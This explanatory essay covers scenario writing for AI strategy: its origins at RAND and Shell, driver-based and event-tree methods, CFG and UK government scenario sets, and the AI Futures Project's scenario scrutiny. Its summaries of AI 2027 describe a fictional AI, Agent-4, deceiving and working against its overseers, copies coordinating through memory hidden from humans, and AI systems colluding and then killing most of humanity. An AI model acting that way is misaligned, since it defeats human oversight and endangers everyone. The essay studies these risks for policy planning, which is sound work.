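# Scenario writing as a method for testing strategy on AI futures

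## What is scenario writing, and why use it to plan for advanced AI?

Scenario writing is a method for thinking about an uncertain future by describing, step by step, one way events might unfold. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, began using it soon after the Second World War to think about nuclear conflict. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell adapted it to business around 1970. Since about 2020, AI strategy researchers have used it to ask what governments and companies should do as AI systems approach and perhaps exceed human ability.

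A scenario is a concrete, ordered account of how the future might go, offered as one possibility among several. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* describes it as an attempt to set out, in some detail, events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Plausibility is the usual standard, and length matters much less. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) collected scenarios from 119 news readers, content creators and technology developers, asking each for only about 300 words with a setting, characters, and a plot that ends in harm from AI-generated news.

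Scenarios about advanced AI share a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress that occurs because AI systems do AI research and each improved system is better at developing the next. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Alignment becomes harder to check as systems become more capable. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, therefore treats alignment as solved in its scenarios only if a known method works even where humans can no longer give the system accurate feedback.

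### Scenarios, forecasts, visions and plans

A good example of an AI scenario is *What 2026 looks like* (2021), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, excitement about chatbots peaks in 2023 and fades in 2024, when many promised applications fail to work. In 2025 AI systems learn to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts, and in 2026 the same technology finally makes AI assistants useful for serious work. Each step explains the next, so a reader who doubts the ending can point to the step where the story went wrong.

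A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models under human direction, cites a 2023 survey of AI experts. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two milestones that sound similar. Such dates are useful because they can eventually be checked, but they leave out how the machines arrive, who controls them and how people respond, all of which a scenario has to describe.

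A vision is a picture of a future that somebody wants, such as the call for a democratic, multinational project to develop AGI. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario AI 2027 (April 2025), describes that call as a proposal that sounds good and may have very little behind it. A plan is a set of actions for a particular actor, such as the "policy playbook" the same group promised, with recommendations for the US government during the transition to advanced AI. A story in which the government follows those recommendations, and companies and rival states respond, is a scenario.

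These categories overlap, because a story written as a best guess is also a forecast. AI 2027 takes the form of a story, but the AI Futures Project calls it a "descriptive forecast". In 2021, Kokotajlo likewise aimed for a trajectory that he could not replace with a clearly more plausible one of similar detail.

### Three questions a scenario can answer

In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) sort scenario studies by what the user wants to know, which handles this overlap fairly well. Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?", explorative ones "what can happen?", and prescriptive ones (which they call "normative") "how can we reach a specific target?". They include the predictive kind because so many practitioners call it a scenario, though they acknowledge that Kahn, who founded the method, would have refused to.

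AI 2027 is predictive in this sense. Its writers have to defend it as likely, or at least as more likely than other stories that are similarly detailed.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is explorative. Its five scenarios run from *Slow Burn*, where AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected, to *Take-Off*, where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The office gives no likelihoods and says that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios, so calling *Take-Off* improbable does not refute the report. Critics can fairly fault an explorative set for omitting an important future or including an internally inconsistent scenario.

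Prescriptive scenarios come in two versions that are easy to confuse. In the textbook version, which Aalto University describes in its guide to the typology, the writer works backward from a desired end state. In the AI Futures Project's version, the writer puts a recommended policy into the story and keeps asking what happens next. AI 2040: Plan A (July 2026) is the main recent scenario built around a recommended plan. Working forward can reveal that the policy doesn't lead to the desired ending, while working backward assumes that ending and only looks for a route to it. Kokotajlo was making this point in 2021 when he complained that most stories are written backwards, with events arranged to suit a conclusion, though reality runs from past to future.

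### From nuclear war to the oil shock

In the late 1940s, Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at RAND, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, a film-industry acquaintance in southern California, suggested calling them "scenarios", according to Art Kleiner's *The man who saw the future* in strategy+business. Kahn reached the wider public with *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960, and by 1962 he had left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute, according to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*.

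No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so he had no real cases to study. The Hudson Institute's list of uses for scenarios includes providing artificial "case histories" where real examples are scarce, and forcing analysts to consider details they could skip in an abstract discussion. In the abstract, no particular set of details seems worth working through, so analysts work through none, even though a few arbitrary cases would teach them something. A long scenario also gives them a feel for the branching points, where a critical choice sends events one way or another.

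A similar practice grew up in France around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), the Americans came to attach probabilities to outcomes, while the French concentrated on what ought to happen. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, who built Shell's system, knew both schools but did neither, and wanted scenarios above all to be plausible.

Shell turned to scenario writing because its planning relied on forecasts, and its own long-range studies had begun to suggest that the forecasts would fail. Wack, then at Shell's French company, ran an early trial that built four scenarios from two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would keep favouring its national oil companies. The scenarios were almost useless for making decisions. A later set of four worldwide scenarios, presented to Shell's top managers, was internally consistent and covered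 a wide range of futures, but the managers could do nothing with it either. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, calls these "first-generation" scenarios, which lay out the obvious uncertainties but give an executive no basis for judgement.

The team's outlook changed when it took the oil-producing states one at a time and asked what each would want. Iran's ratio of reserves to production fell quickly in every scenario, so Iran would have good reason to stop expanding output and press for higher prices. A price rise that had looked uncertain now looked close to certain. In 1972 the planners told Shell's managing directors that an energy crisis was coming, and over the following months they spread the message that oil might rise from about $2 a barrel to as much as $10. The price reached $13 by 1975, a rise Shell had prepared for without anticipating its timing.

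The Shell story is the founding success of scenario planning, and Harvard Business Review cites a US government estimate that 85 per cent of the scenario studies in one survey derived from Shell's process. The evidence is weaker than this reputation suggests, because it concerns one famous case and comes largely from Wack himself and from admirers. Kleiner, himself an admirer, reports that Shell often ignored its own scenarios and made very costly investments that they might have prevented. He also mentions old scenarios that never came true. The Shell story better supports a narrower lesson, that the planners learned more from working out what each party wanted than from combining the obvious uncertainties.

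### Why AI strategists took it up

Scenarios were a marginal technique in AI forecasting in 2020. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda based on the opinions of 15 experts, lists "concrete scenarios" as one topic among many and classes scenario analysis as an auxiliary technique alongside statistical and judgemental methods.

The following June, *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described an event that Kokotajlo organised with Katja Grace, an AI forecasting researcher. Participants would write future histories of the world and then challenge implausible steps in one another's, with questions such as "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" *What 2026 looks like* came out of this workshop. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 taking that history as given, and continued this way to 2026. He reported that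 the work made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future", and he expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story. He published it anyway, partly because most serious discussion of AI's future was highly abstract and almost nobody was attempting this kind of detail.

Kahn's reason applies with little change. Nobody has yet lived through an intelligence explosion, and the Centre for Future Generations argues that the pace of AI progress, the use of AI in AI research and the uncertain geopolitics all limit what we can learn from historical analogies. An invented case can partly fill the gap. It can show that a chain of events is internally consistent, but not how often such chains occur.

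Wack's lesson about actors may matter even more, because the outcome of an AI policy depends on what companies and governments do once they see it coming. A state that signs an agreement to slow AI development may look for a way out of it, and a company that pauses may hand the lead to a competitor. A probability alone is little help here. As Sarma and colleagues point out, an official who learns that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would raise or lower that chance. Writing out the sequence of events forces the author to work out how each party would respond.

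The speed of AI progress is another reason to use scenarios. Wack objected that forecasts mostly assume tomorrow will resemble today, so they are often right but fail at the turning points, where managers need them most. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent. AI has been even harder to forecast. Between two expert surveys a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. It rose from roughly 4 minutes of work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

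Scenarios also become outdated at this pace. The office developed its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and issued a replacement in June 2026. Forecasts are weak, but planners still need them. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and investment have real predictive value, and they advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising plans for a single date. That advice seems right, because a scenario writer who ignored the trends would just be making things up.

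### Exploring many futures, or testing one plan

In AI strategy, "scenario work" can refer to two different exercises. Scenario planning, which Shell used and the Government Office for Science uses, explores a range of futures so that an organisation can prepare for several of them. Scenario scrutiny is the AI Futures Project's term for testing one plan by trying to write a plausible, detailed scenario in which it succeeds.

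The Government Office for Science deliberately left UK policy interventions out of its five futures. A department brings its own policy to each future and asks, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" In scenario scrutiny, by contrast, the policy is part of the story from the start and drives what happens. An author who cannot find a plausible path from the policy to a good outcome has good reason to doubt the policy.

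An author who finds a plausible success story for a plan learns less than one who cannot find any. The AI Futures Project treats such a story as an entry requirement, like the blueprint and cost estimate that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client should demand both but should not award the contract on that basis alone. The story shows only that the plan worked in one imagined world, whose details the plan's advocate may have chosen.

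So planners need both exercises. Testing a vague policy against five futures gives only vague answers, and scrutiny is a good way to find out whether the policy is definite enough to test. But the AI Futures Project names anchoring on a single scenario as perhaps the biggest risk of its method, since even an author's best guess may be unlikely to come true. Its remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and branching points.

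## How do analysts choose the points where the future branches?

A set of scenarios is useful only if the scenarios differ in ways that matter to the decision. Analysts usually look for those differences in drivers, the uncertain factors that shape how a scenario unfolds, such as the pace of AI progress or relations between the United States and China. A scenario often branches when a driver's value is settled, for example when a huge training run succeeds or disappoints, or when governments sign a treaty or abandon it.

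### From a list of drivers to a set of stories

Analysts normally start with far too many factors. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began with 25, including a global recession, weak security at AI companies, the 2024 US election and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Analysts then rank the factors by impact and uncertainty. They include those with a large impact and little uncertainty in every scenario as shared background, and can leave out uncertain factors that would change little. They vary the factors that rank high on both, which the Government Office for Science calls "critical uncertainties". In 2023 the Office chose five: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics.

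CFG used a different filter, asking first whether a factor could change large decisions, such as where billions in AI investment go, and then whether it was causally independent of the others. CFG excluded a recession as too far "upstream" because it would matter mainly by reducing developers' funding. It also excluded mass unemployment, which would follow from what AI systems could do, as too far "downstream". Nine factors remained. The filter is useful because two factors that always move together are really one. It also determines which causes can serve as turning points, and it removed public backlash.

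Each driver then needs a few possible values, defined precisely enough that two people would agree on which one applies. CFG used only yes or no. AI research counts as automated if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. An international agreement counts only if at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the development of the most powerful models. Thresholds like these make a scenario checkable, but they put a 2.9-fold speed-up in the same category as no speed-up.

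After that, the analyst combines the values, discards the inconsistent combinations, picks a small, varied set from the rest, and writes a story for each. Methods differ most in how many drivers they combine.

### The two-axis grid and morphological analysis

The simplest method keeps only two drivers and makes each one an axis with two ends. The four corners of the resulting grid become four scenarios. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes this as common workshop practice, with the two most uncertain drivers on the axes. A grid is easy to remember and to explain to a minister. But everything outside the two axes has to follow from them or stay fixed. Wack's first trial at Shell, which also crossed two uncertainties, produced scenarios that were nearly useless for decisions.

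A grid of two variables may explain little about how analysts chose their scenarios. CFG's *The future of AI* introduces its five scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. Those variables allow only four combinations, so at least two scenarios must share a combination and differ in some other way. The grid helps readers understand the scenarios, but CFG built the set by other means.

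Analysts can use morphological analysis when there are more than two drivers. They list every combination of the drivers' values, check whether each pair of values can occur together, and eliminate every combination that contains an impossible pair.

An analyst might start with five yes-or-no drivers: whether AI research becomes automated, whether the US and China enter an all-out AI race, whether powerful open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) exist, whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, and whether a binding international agreement exists. These give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. If the analyst rules out an all-out race without automated research, the other three drivers can still vary, so the rule removes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations and leaves 24. The analyst might also rule out combinations where powerful open-weight models exist and safeguards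 prevent large-scale misuse. There are 8 of these in the original 32, but the first rule has already removed 2, so the second removes 6 more and leaves 18.

The second rule removed exactly a quarter of what remained because it concerned two other drivers. If it had also involved automated research, the number removed would have depended on how much the two rules overlapped. For example, ruling out "no automated research, no safeguards" after the first rule would have left 20.

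With so few drivers, checking pairs saves no work. Five yes-or-no drivers form 10 pairs, each with 4 possible pairs of values, so the analyst must judge 40 pairs of values to sort 32 full combinations. Checking pairs saves work when there are more drivers or more values per driver. Nine yes-or-no drivers give 512 full combinations but only 144 pairs of values, and six drivers with five values each give 15,625 full combinations but only 375 pairs of values.

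Checking drivers in pairs misses contradictions that arise only when three are combined, and CFG found one. If one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else, and the leading US developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, then the front-runner can hardly be an American company. CFG thought this combination was possible only under a multilateral agreement to coordinate development, so it ruled out the two conditions occurring without such an agreement, although any two of the three are consistent.

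### Event trees

A combination of driver values describes where the world ends up, but not the order of events. An event tree adds that order by starting from one initial event and splitting at each later question, such as whether a secret leaks or a regulator acts. Each path from the root to a tip outlines a scenario. A question appears only on the branches where it arises.

The analyst can also attach a probability to each event, which must be conditional on everything earlier on that path having happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company's staff have written a damaging internal memo that has a 60 per cent chance of leaking. If it leaks, the company's overseers have a 50 per cent chance of voting to slow development. If it stays secret, they have a 10 per cent chance. A leak followed by a slowdown then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and a slowdown without a leak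 has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the total chance of a slowdown is 0.34. An analyst who forgot that the leak affects the vote, and multiplied 0.6 by 0.34, would put the first path at about 0.20, a third too low.

Each added step makes the whole path less likely. If half of the slowdowns that follow a leak lead to proof that the AI system is dangerous, the probability of that whole story drops to 0.15, even though no step in it was unlikely. This usually happens with detailed scenarios, which is a good reason not to treat a vivid scenario as a likely one.

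CFG considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and study the decisions leading to it. The Government Office for Science assigned no likelihoods to its scenarios either. Both sets of scenarios are therefore closer to morphological analysis than to an event tree, even where the stories branch.

### How CFG got from 512 combinations to ten endings

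CFG's nine drivers gave 512 combinations. Its team then discarded pairs and triplets that it judged "inconsistent, implausible, or irrelevant", which are three different reasons. The triplet about the front-runner comes close to a logical contradiction. CFG dropped an all-out US–China race without automated research because it thought AI would not become a top security priority without very fast gains, which is a judgement about politics. It also left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, a world it said was not unlikely, because it considered misuse more useful for policymakers to think about. The selection rule is therefore part of the reason that powerful open models lead to disaster in this set.

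CFG also excluded worlds where AI research is not automated and alignment remains unsolved, reasoning that misalignment matters less when AI systems are less capable. Taken literally, this would rule out the most ordinary future with slow progress. The exclusion makes more sense as a rule to ignore the alignment driver whenever progress is slow.

Together, these four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. (Merging the slow worlds instead of deleting them gives the same count.) CFG ended up with about ten storylines by grouping similar futures, which a consistency check cannot do. The team asked whether changing a driver would alter what a policymaker should do. If not, it merged that variation into another scenario or dropped it. CFG acknowledges that the grouping lost some nuances, and that it wanted no more than ten scenarios to avoid overwhelming readers.

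CFG then consulted 20 outside experts, deliberately chosen without direct industry ties, and revised the branches. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense rivalry between several powers was just as plausible, so CFG included both endings. After Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models, CFG rewrote one ending of its fastest scenario to include a more dispersed set of developers. The final set has five scenarios, *Plateau*, *Big AI*, *Diplomacy*, *Arms Race* and *Take-off*, with two endings each. Scenarios that begin alike share their opening text until a distinctive event separates them.

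*Plateau* has the clearest branching point. By the start of 2027, AI progress has stalled for lack of good training data, and a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on one last training run with five times more computation than any public model has used. In the ending *A bright winter*, the run brings only modest gains. AI stocks crash and investors pull out, but cheap, useful systems keep spreading, and by 2029 AI is one tool among many. In *Decentralised mayhem*, the run succeeds. Rivals learn the secrets behind it, and another company releases an open-weight model of similar ability four months later. By December 2027 a research collective has broken the protections on that model, and waves of automated hacking follow. The US, the EU and China eventually ban the open publication of large models.

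The fork between these futures depends on a fact about technology that the company discovers by spending the money, so nobody in the story chooses between them. *Plateau* can therefore test whether a policy works in both futures, but it can't show a government how to bring about the better one. The decisions a government could influence come later, when officials treat the breakthrough as an isolated success and decline to regulate open models.

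### How the UK government chose its five

The Government Office for Science made its 2023 scenarios in a similar way, combining workshops with morphological analysis and drawing on more than 70 experts. It gave each of its five uncertainties two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which produced the 32 combinations in the worked example. Testing each outcome against every other left 13 combinations. The experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

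Bias can enter most easily in the choice among consistent futures. The vote brings many people's preferences into that choice, but it does not remove bias, since experts may favour futures they already know how to discuss.

For the 2026 update, the office kept broadly the same uncertainties but separated job losses from adoption, which brought the number of drivers to six. Peer reviewers had warned against confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. The office also replaced the two-ended choice with a five-point scale. The end points are relative, so a capability score of 1 still means systems far more capable than those of 2026.

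The five new scenarios fall into three groups according to how fast AI advances, and the other drivers distinguish the scenarios within each group. *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* both score 1 on capability, with progress slowing after 2028. It slows in *Slow Burn* because of limited computing power, the limits of current designs and a shortage of specialised data, and in *Open Frontier* because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains. The two differ more in access, where *Slow Burn* scores 3 and *Open Frontier* scores 5. In *Open Frontier*, many companies and countries compete at the leading edge, freely available models are nearly as good as closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* share a faster rate of progress but differ in whether people stay involved in most tasks or lose their jobs in large numbers.

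The office added *Augmented Growth* for a different reason, which was to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. That is a reasonable aim for a document that every department will use, but it means the mix of good and bad futures in the set reflects an editorial decision and doesn't show how likely each kind is.

The office admits that its scenarios generally assume adoption rises with capability. The set leaves out a possible world in which AI is very powerful but hardly anyone uses it because of cost, law or distrust. That may be the most important omission for a department planning public services.

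### AI 2027 and its single fork

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* one period at a time, rather than from a grid. They started with the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. They then threw the story away and started again, "many times" according to the foreword, before they had a version they found plausible. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the roles of governments, companies or AI systems, and on feedback from more than 100 people.

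The AI Futures Project's scenario first ended in disaster, an outcome the group had not aimed for. The group then added a second, more hopeful branch that started from roughly the same premises. This branch went through several iterations, and the group found it harder to write because the story had to reach a good outcome from a difficult position.

The fork comes in October 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is using a system called Agent-4 to do most of its research. Its safety researchers have found evidence, all of it circumstantial, that Agent-4 is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The researchers want OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese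 rival is only two months behind. The chief executive proposes a compromise in which OpenBrain adds safety training and closer monitoring but continues at almost full speed.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate, so the copies have to write to one another in English, which people and weaker AI systems can read. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who isolate older copies of Agent-4, ask each the same questions and catch them in contradictory lies. This provides enough evidence to shut the system down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English and makes research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. In response to the lost speed, the President uses emergency powers in November to shut down the projects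 of the five trailing US companies and sell most of their computing power.

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps going. American and Chinese AI systems eventually settle on a common successor, which inherits the distorted goals of both. A robot economy spreads across the world, and in 2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The two endings of AI 2027 differ in more than the vote that separates them, so comparing them is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The writers reached the first ending by asking what would probably happen next, and the second by asking what would most likely keep humans in control. The slowdown ending also needs the researchers' methods for exposing lies to work within weeks and the President to protect OpenBrain's lead. Together, the endings make a good case that a slowdown could matter, but they cannot show how often it would be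 enough. The AI Futures Project prefers the slowdown ending to the race, though it declines to recommend that ending as a plan and disagrees with many of the choices in both.

A single fork also holds the other drivers fixed. In both endings of AI 2027, OpenBrain's competitors start 3 to 9 months behind. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each one month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. If a committee votes to slow down in that world, OpenBrain faces losing its lead much sooner, and neither ending of AI 2027 tested that situation.

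### Do the branches leave out social conflict?

Analysts who start from capability can easily write a story in which technology advances and society merely reacts. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) makes this criticism of accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over economic, cultural and political roles. In the two accounts he examines most closely, feedback only makes matters worse. Citizens look on while their institutions stop serving them, and no organised opposition changes the outcome.

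He expects much more trouble, because people act on what they believe a technology means, and those beliefs can turn into movements. Workers whose income depends on AI might defend it while displaced workers organise against it. Different political systems may adopt AI at different speeds, and some people may resist AI systems simply because they feel the systems limit their freedom. He calls the extreme case a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI. This break could happen before the technology arrives and even prevent it. On this view, some of the most important branching points are not tied to technical milestones.

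The complaint applies to CFG's set, though CFG did consider a public backlash. It defined one as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely, and classed it as upstream because it works by making a halt to AI scaling or an international agreement more likely. But that threshold is very high, and an angry public could also act through a single parliament or a strike, without producing a treaty among 20 countries. In *Decentralised mayhem*, protests do break out in the capitals, but only after the hacking has started, when it is too late to recall the models.

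The UK scenarios have a similar order of causes. In *Slow Burn*, populist parties campaign against AI and discourage some organisations from using it, but the office still groups its scenarios by the rate of technical progress. It calls its approach "techno-political" and accepts that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption.

AI 2027 does better. A technical discovery starts the crisis, but a leak, a hostile public and a divided committee determine what happens next. Without the backlash, the vote might never have taken place. Jedlička himself thinks the scenario may be closer to reality than the gradual accounts, because it includes rivalry between states and confrontation at home. The public has less influence after the vote, though. People remain angry and disagree about what they want, and Congress passes a few payments for displaced workers, while the President,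 the company and its researchers make the important decisions.

History supports part of Jedlička's argument. The Luddites smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and English farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. He concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived, and that suppressed unrest can strengthen the existing order. The record is therefore a good reason to expect resistance but a weaker reason to expect it to redirect the technology. Scenario writers need a branch where resistance redirects the technology and another where it fails to.

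Jedlička acknowledges that he offers no procedure for building such scenarios. An analyst using morphological analysis could partly fill this gap by adding a driver for organised public action, with values such as "scattered", "mostly opposed to AI" and "split into rival camps", and checking it against the other drivers. In the five-driver example, this would triple the 32 combinations to 96 before any exclusions. The harder part is letting public action change the technology, so that a strike or an election can halt a training run, instead of adding protesters to a story whose course is already settled.

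### Choosing scenarios for diversity

Both CFG and the Government Office for Science relied on people to pick a varied set of scenarios at the end. Abdelwahed and colleagues propose having a computer do this. They argue that a workshop can consider only a few factors, that its participants bring their own biases, and that it is impractical to repeat whenever conditions change. They also object that morphological analysis produces an end state without the events that lead to it. Their program, Polyscene, searches for sequences of events and keeps one for each distinct ending it can reach.

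The analyst first writes down the starting situation, the actors and what each one wants, and a list of possible events with the conditions each event requires. The analyst also names the drivers and sets the maximum number of events in a story. Each sequence of events must be consistent, plausible, relevant and challenging. It is plausible if actors do things that serve their aims and the events connect to one another. It is relevant if something the organisation cares about has changed by the end, and challenging if the ending differs from what the organisation already expects. No two scenarios in the set may end with the same driver values.

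Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's situation in 1972. The two drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether the Middle East is at war, which gives four possible endings. With a limit of three events per scenario, the program finds two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importing economy grows. The ending with a united cartel and no war fails the test of challenge because Shell already expected it. The ending with a divided cartel and a war is possible but takes four events, one over the limit.

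With this method, the analyst has to state how far from the present the search should go, a choice that workshop participants make without noticing. Searching further admits stranger futures. No scenario gets priority for seeming familiar or likely.

The main test used relations among six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, each at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 possible patterns. The program found eight scenarios of at most five events, which together included wars between five of the 15 pairs. Three wars broke out among these countries by January 2026, and each is the last event in one of the scenarios. If each war involved one pair, five pairs drawn at random would include all three only about 2 per cent of the time. The program therefore did better than chance, but so would anyone who had followed the news in 2021. The researchers also published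 their rules after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have influenced them. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

The rules would be hard to write for AI strategy. Someone has to specify when a company would pause, what a government wants from an agreement and what an AI system can do once it has escaped control, and people who disagree about AI policy disagree about exactly these things. The program can work through the consequences of these assumptions more thoroughly than a workshop can, but the analyst still has to supply them.

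Analysts also need to define diversity carefully. Polyscene treats two stories as the same if they end with the same driver values, even if different events lead there. If the only driver is whether a treaty exists, a future in which the US and China negotiate a treaty early counts as the same as one in which they sign it after a catastrophe. A government choosing a strategy would want to see both, because the first requires it to act years sooner.

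## How does writing out a plan's consequences expose its faults?

Planners can test a policy in several varied scenarios, but scenario scrutiny, a method the AI Futures Project set out in October 2025, needs only one to begin with. The author writes the policy into a plausible account of the near future, then keeps asking and answering "what happens next?" until the story reaches an outcome. At each step the author checks whether anyone in the story has an obviously better move than the one they make. If someone does, the author has to rewrite the step or explain why they don't take it.

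The AI Futures Project compares writing out a plan's consequences to planning an invasion. A general could propose landing everyone on the coast and driving inland to the capital. A more useful plan would specify which army group takes which beach and city, by what date, and where it digs in against the expected counterattack. These details give colleagues specific claims to check for mistakes, which the vague plan mostly lacks. A policy scenario can be much shorter than AI 2027, and the group thinks even one page is better than nothing.

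The author may assume that a government adopts the policy, but has to predict everything that follows. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* explicitly separates its recommendation that governments carry out the plan from its predictions of the later effects. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander, describes the rule in practice. The story assumes that the United States acts wisely, but other countries have to behave believably and obstruct American plans when they have reason to. Without this rule, an author could make almost any policy appear to work by having everyone cooperate.

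Advocates rarely test their own policies by writing out the consequences. The AI Futures Project suspects they don't want to discover awkward problems, and that scrutinising a rival's policy is a lot of work for little gain in a debate.

### The faults it can find

The simplest fault is an empty appeal to good values. The call for a democratic, multinational AGI project may be one. To put that call in a scenario, an advocate has to decide which countries get a vote, who controls the computers, and what happens when one member wants to go faster than the rest. Writing down the answers turns a slogan into a proposal, but some advocates will discover that they don't have any.

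A policy can also rest on a bad analogy. In earlier waves of automation, displaced workers eventually moved into new kinds of jobs, so governments might expect retraining programmes to work again. But suppose AI can do all office work as well as people can. Some office workers retrain for manual jobs, or for jobs where customers want a human. The author then has to ask whether there are enough of these jobs, and how long it will take automated researchers to build robots that can do the manual ones. If the robots arrive soon, the manual jobs will disappear shortly after workers retrain for them.

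Some strategies have a goal but no account of what happens after reaching it. Many people want the United States to beat China to AGI. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom the AI Futures Project quotes, asks what the country would do with a one-year lead while China raced to catch up. It could sabotage Chinese AI projects by hacking, threaten air strikes, license its technology to China, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth before China's systems arrived. These options lead to very different worlds, and a plan to "win the race" doesn't specify which one to take.

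Optimistic assumptions are harder to notice because an author can make one just by leaving something out. A story about an AI safety treaty, for example, may leave out the signatories' attempts to escape it. The AI Futures Project recommends looking for such gaps with "what if?" questions. What if alignment is much harder than the author expects? What if a chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator? What if AGI takes longer than expected, giving China time to build its own supply of advanced chips?

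Writing out the steps can also expose inconsistencies, because a later event may depend on something that nobody did earlier. The AI Futures Project found one in its own draft, where a pause agreed by the US and China relied on verification technology that did not yet exist.

Finally, a policy can work as intended and still miss the main problem. The group's example is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm.

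### A liability law in the world of AI 2027

Suppose Congress makes the developers of the most advanced AI systems strictly liable in 2026, meaning they must pay for harm their systems cause even if they were careful. Suppose also that events then unfold as they do in AI 2027. The law may do some good at first. OpenBrain might cancel a risky public product because it expects lawsuits.

By the autumn of 2027, the main danger is inside the company, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. If it continues, it may lose control of the system. If it shuts Agent-4 down, it cripples its research and gives its Chinese rival, DeepCent, the lead.

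The liability law barely affects this choice. Agent-4 has not yet harmed anyone outside the company, so nobody has grounds to sue. If Agent-4 takes control, there may be no functioning court to award damages, and if it causes no harm, OpenBrain owes nothing. Holding American companies liable also does nothing to slow DeepCent.

A supporter of liability can reply that AI 2027 is the wrong scenario. If the main danger is that criminals will misuse AI, courts will still be working after an attack, and the prospect of paying the victims gives developers a reason to add safeguards. The AI Futures Project accepts this reply. The two sides can then argue about which future is more plausible, and this is more useful than arguing about whether liability sounds sensible. The group objects to people who already expect a race and misaligned AI but still recommend liability.

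Another defence is that liability is one policy in a larger package and only has to solve part of the problem. The AI Futures Project accepts this too, and says that scrutiny is most useful for comprehensive plans. For a smaller policy it suggests a different test, in which the author writes out the future they expect, adds the policy and sees what changes. The policy may be worthwhile even if the ending stays the same. The author then looks for a scenario in which the policy does matter, and asks how likely that scenario is and how much they had to distort their original story to reach it.

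In such a scenario for liability, OpenBrain's insurer might fear enormous claims and refuse to cover the company unless outside experts inspect the systems it uses internally. Those experts might find evidence of deception months before the October crisis. This story requires a law that covers internal systems, an insurer that knows what to look for, and a company that needs insurance. By writing it down, a supporter learns what the bill should contain. The defence is a good one, since liability could be a useful part of a package even though it would not settle the decision about Agent-4.

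### Does anyone have a better move?

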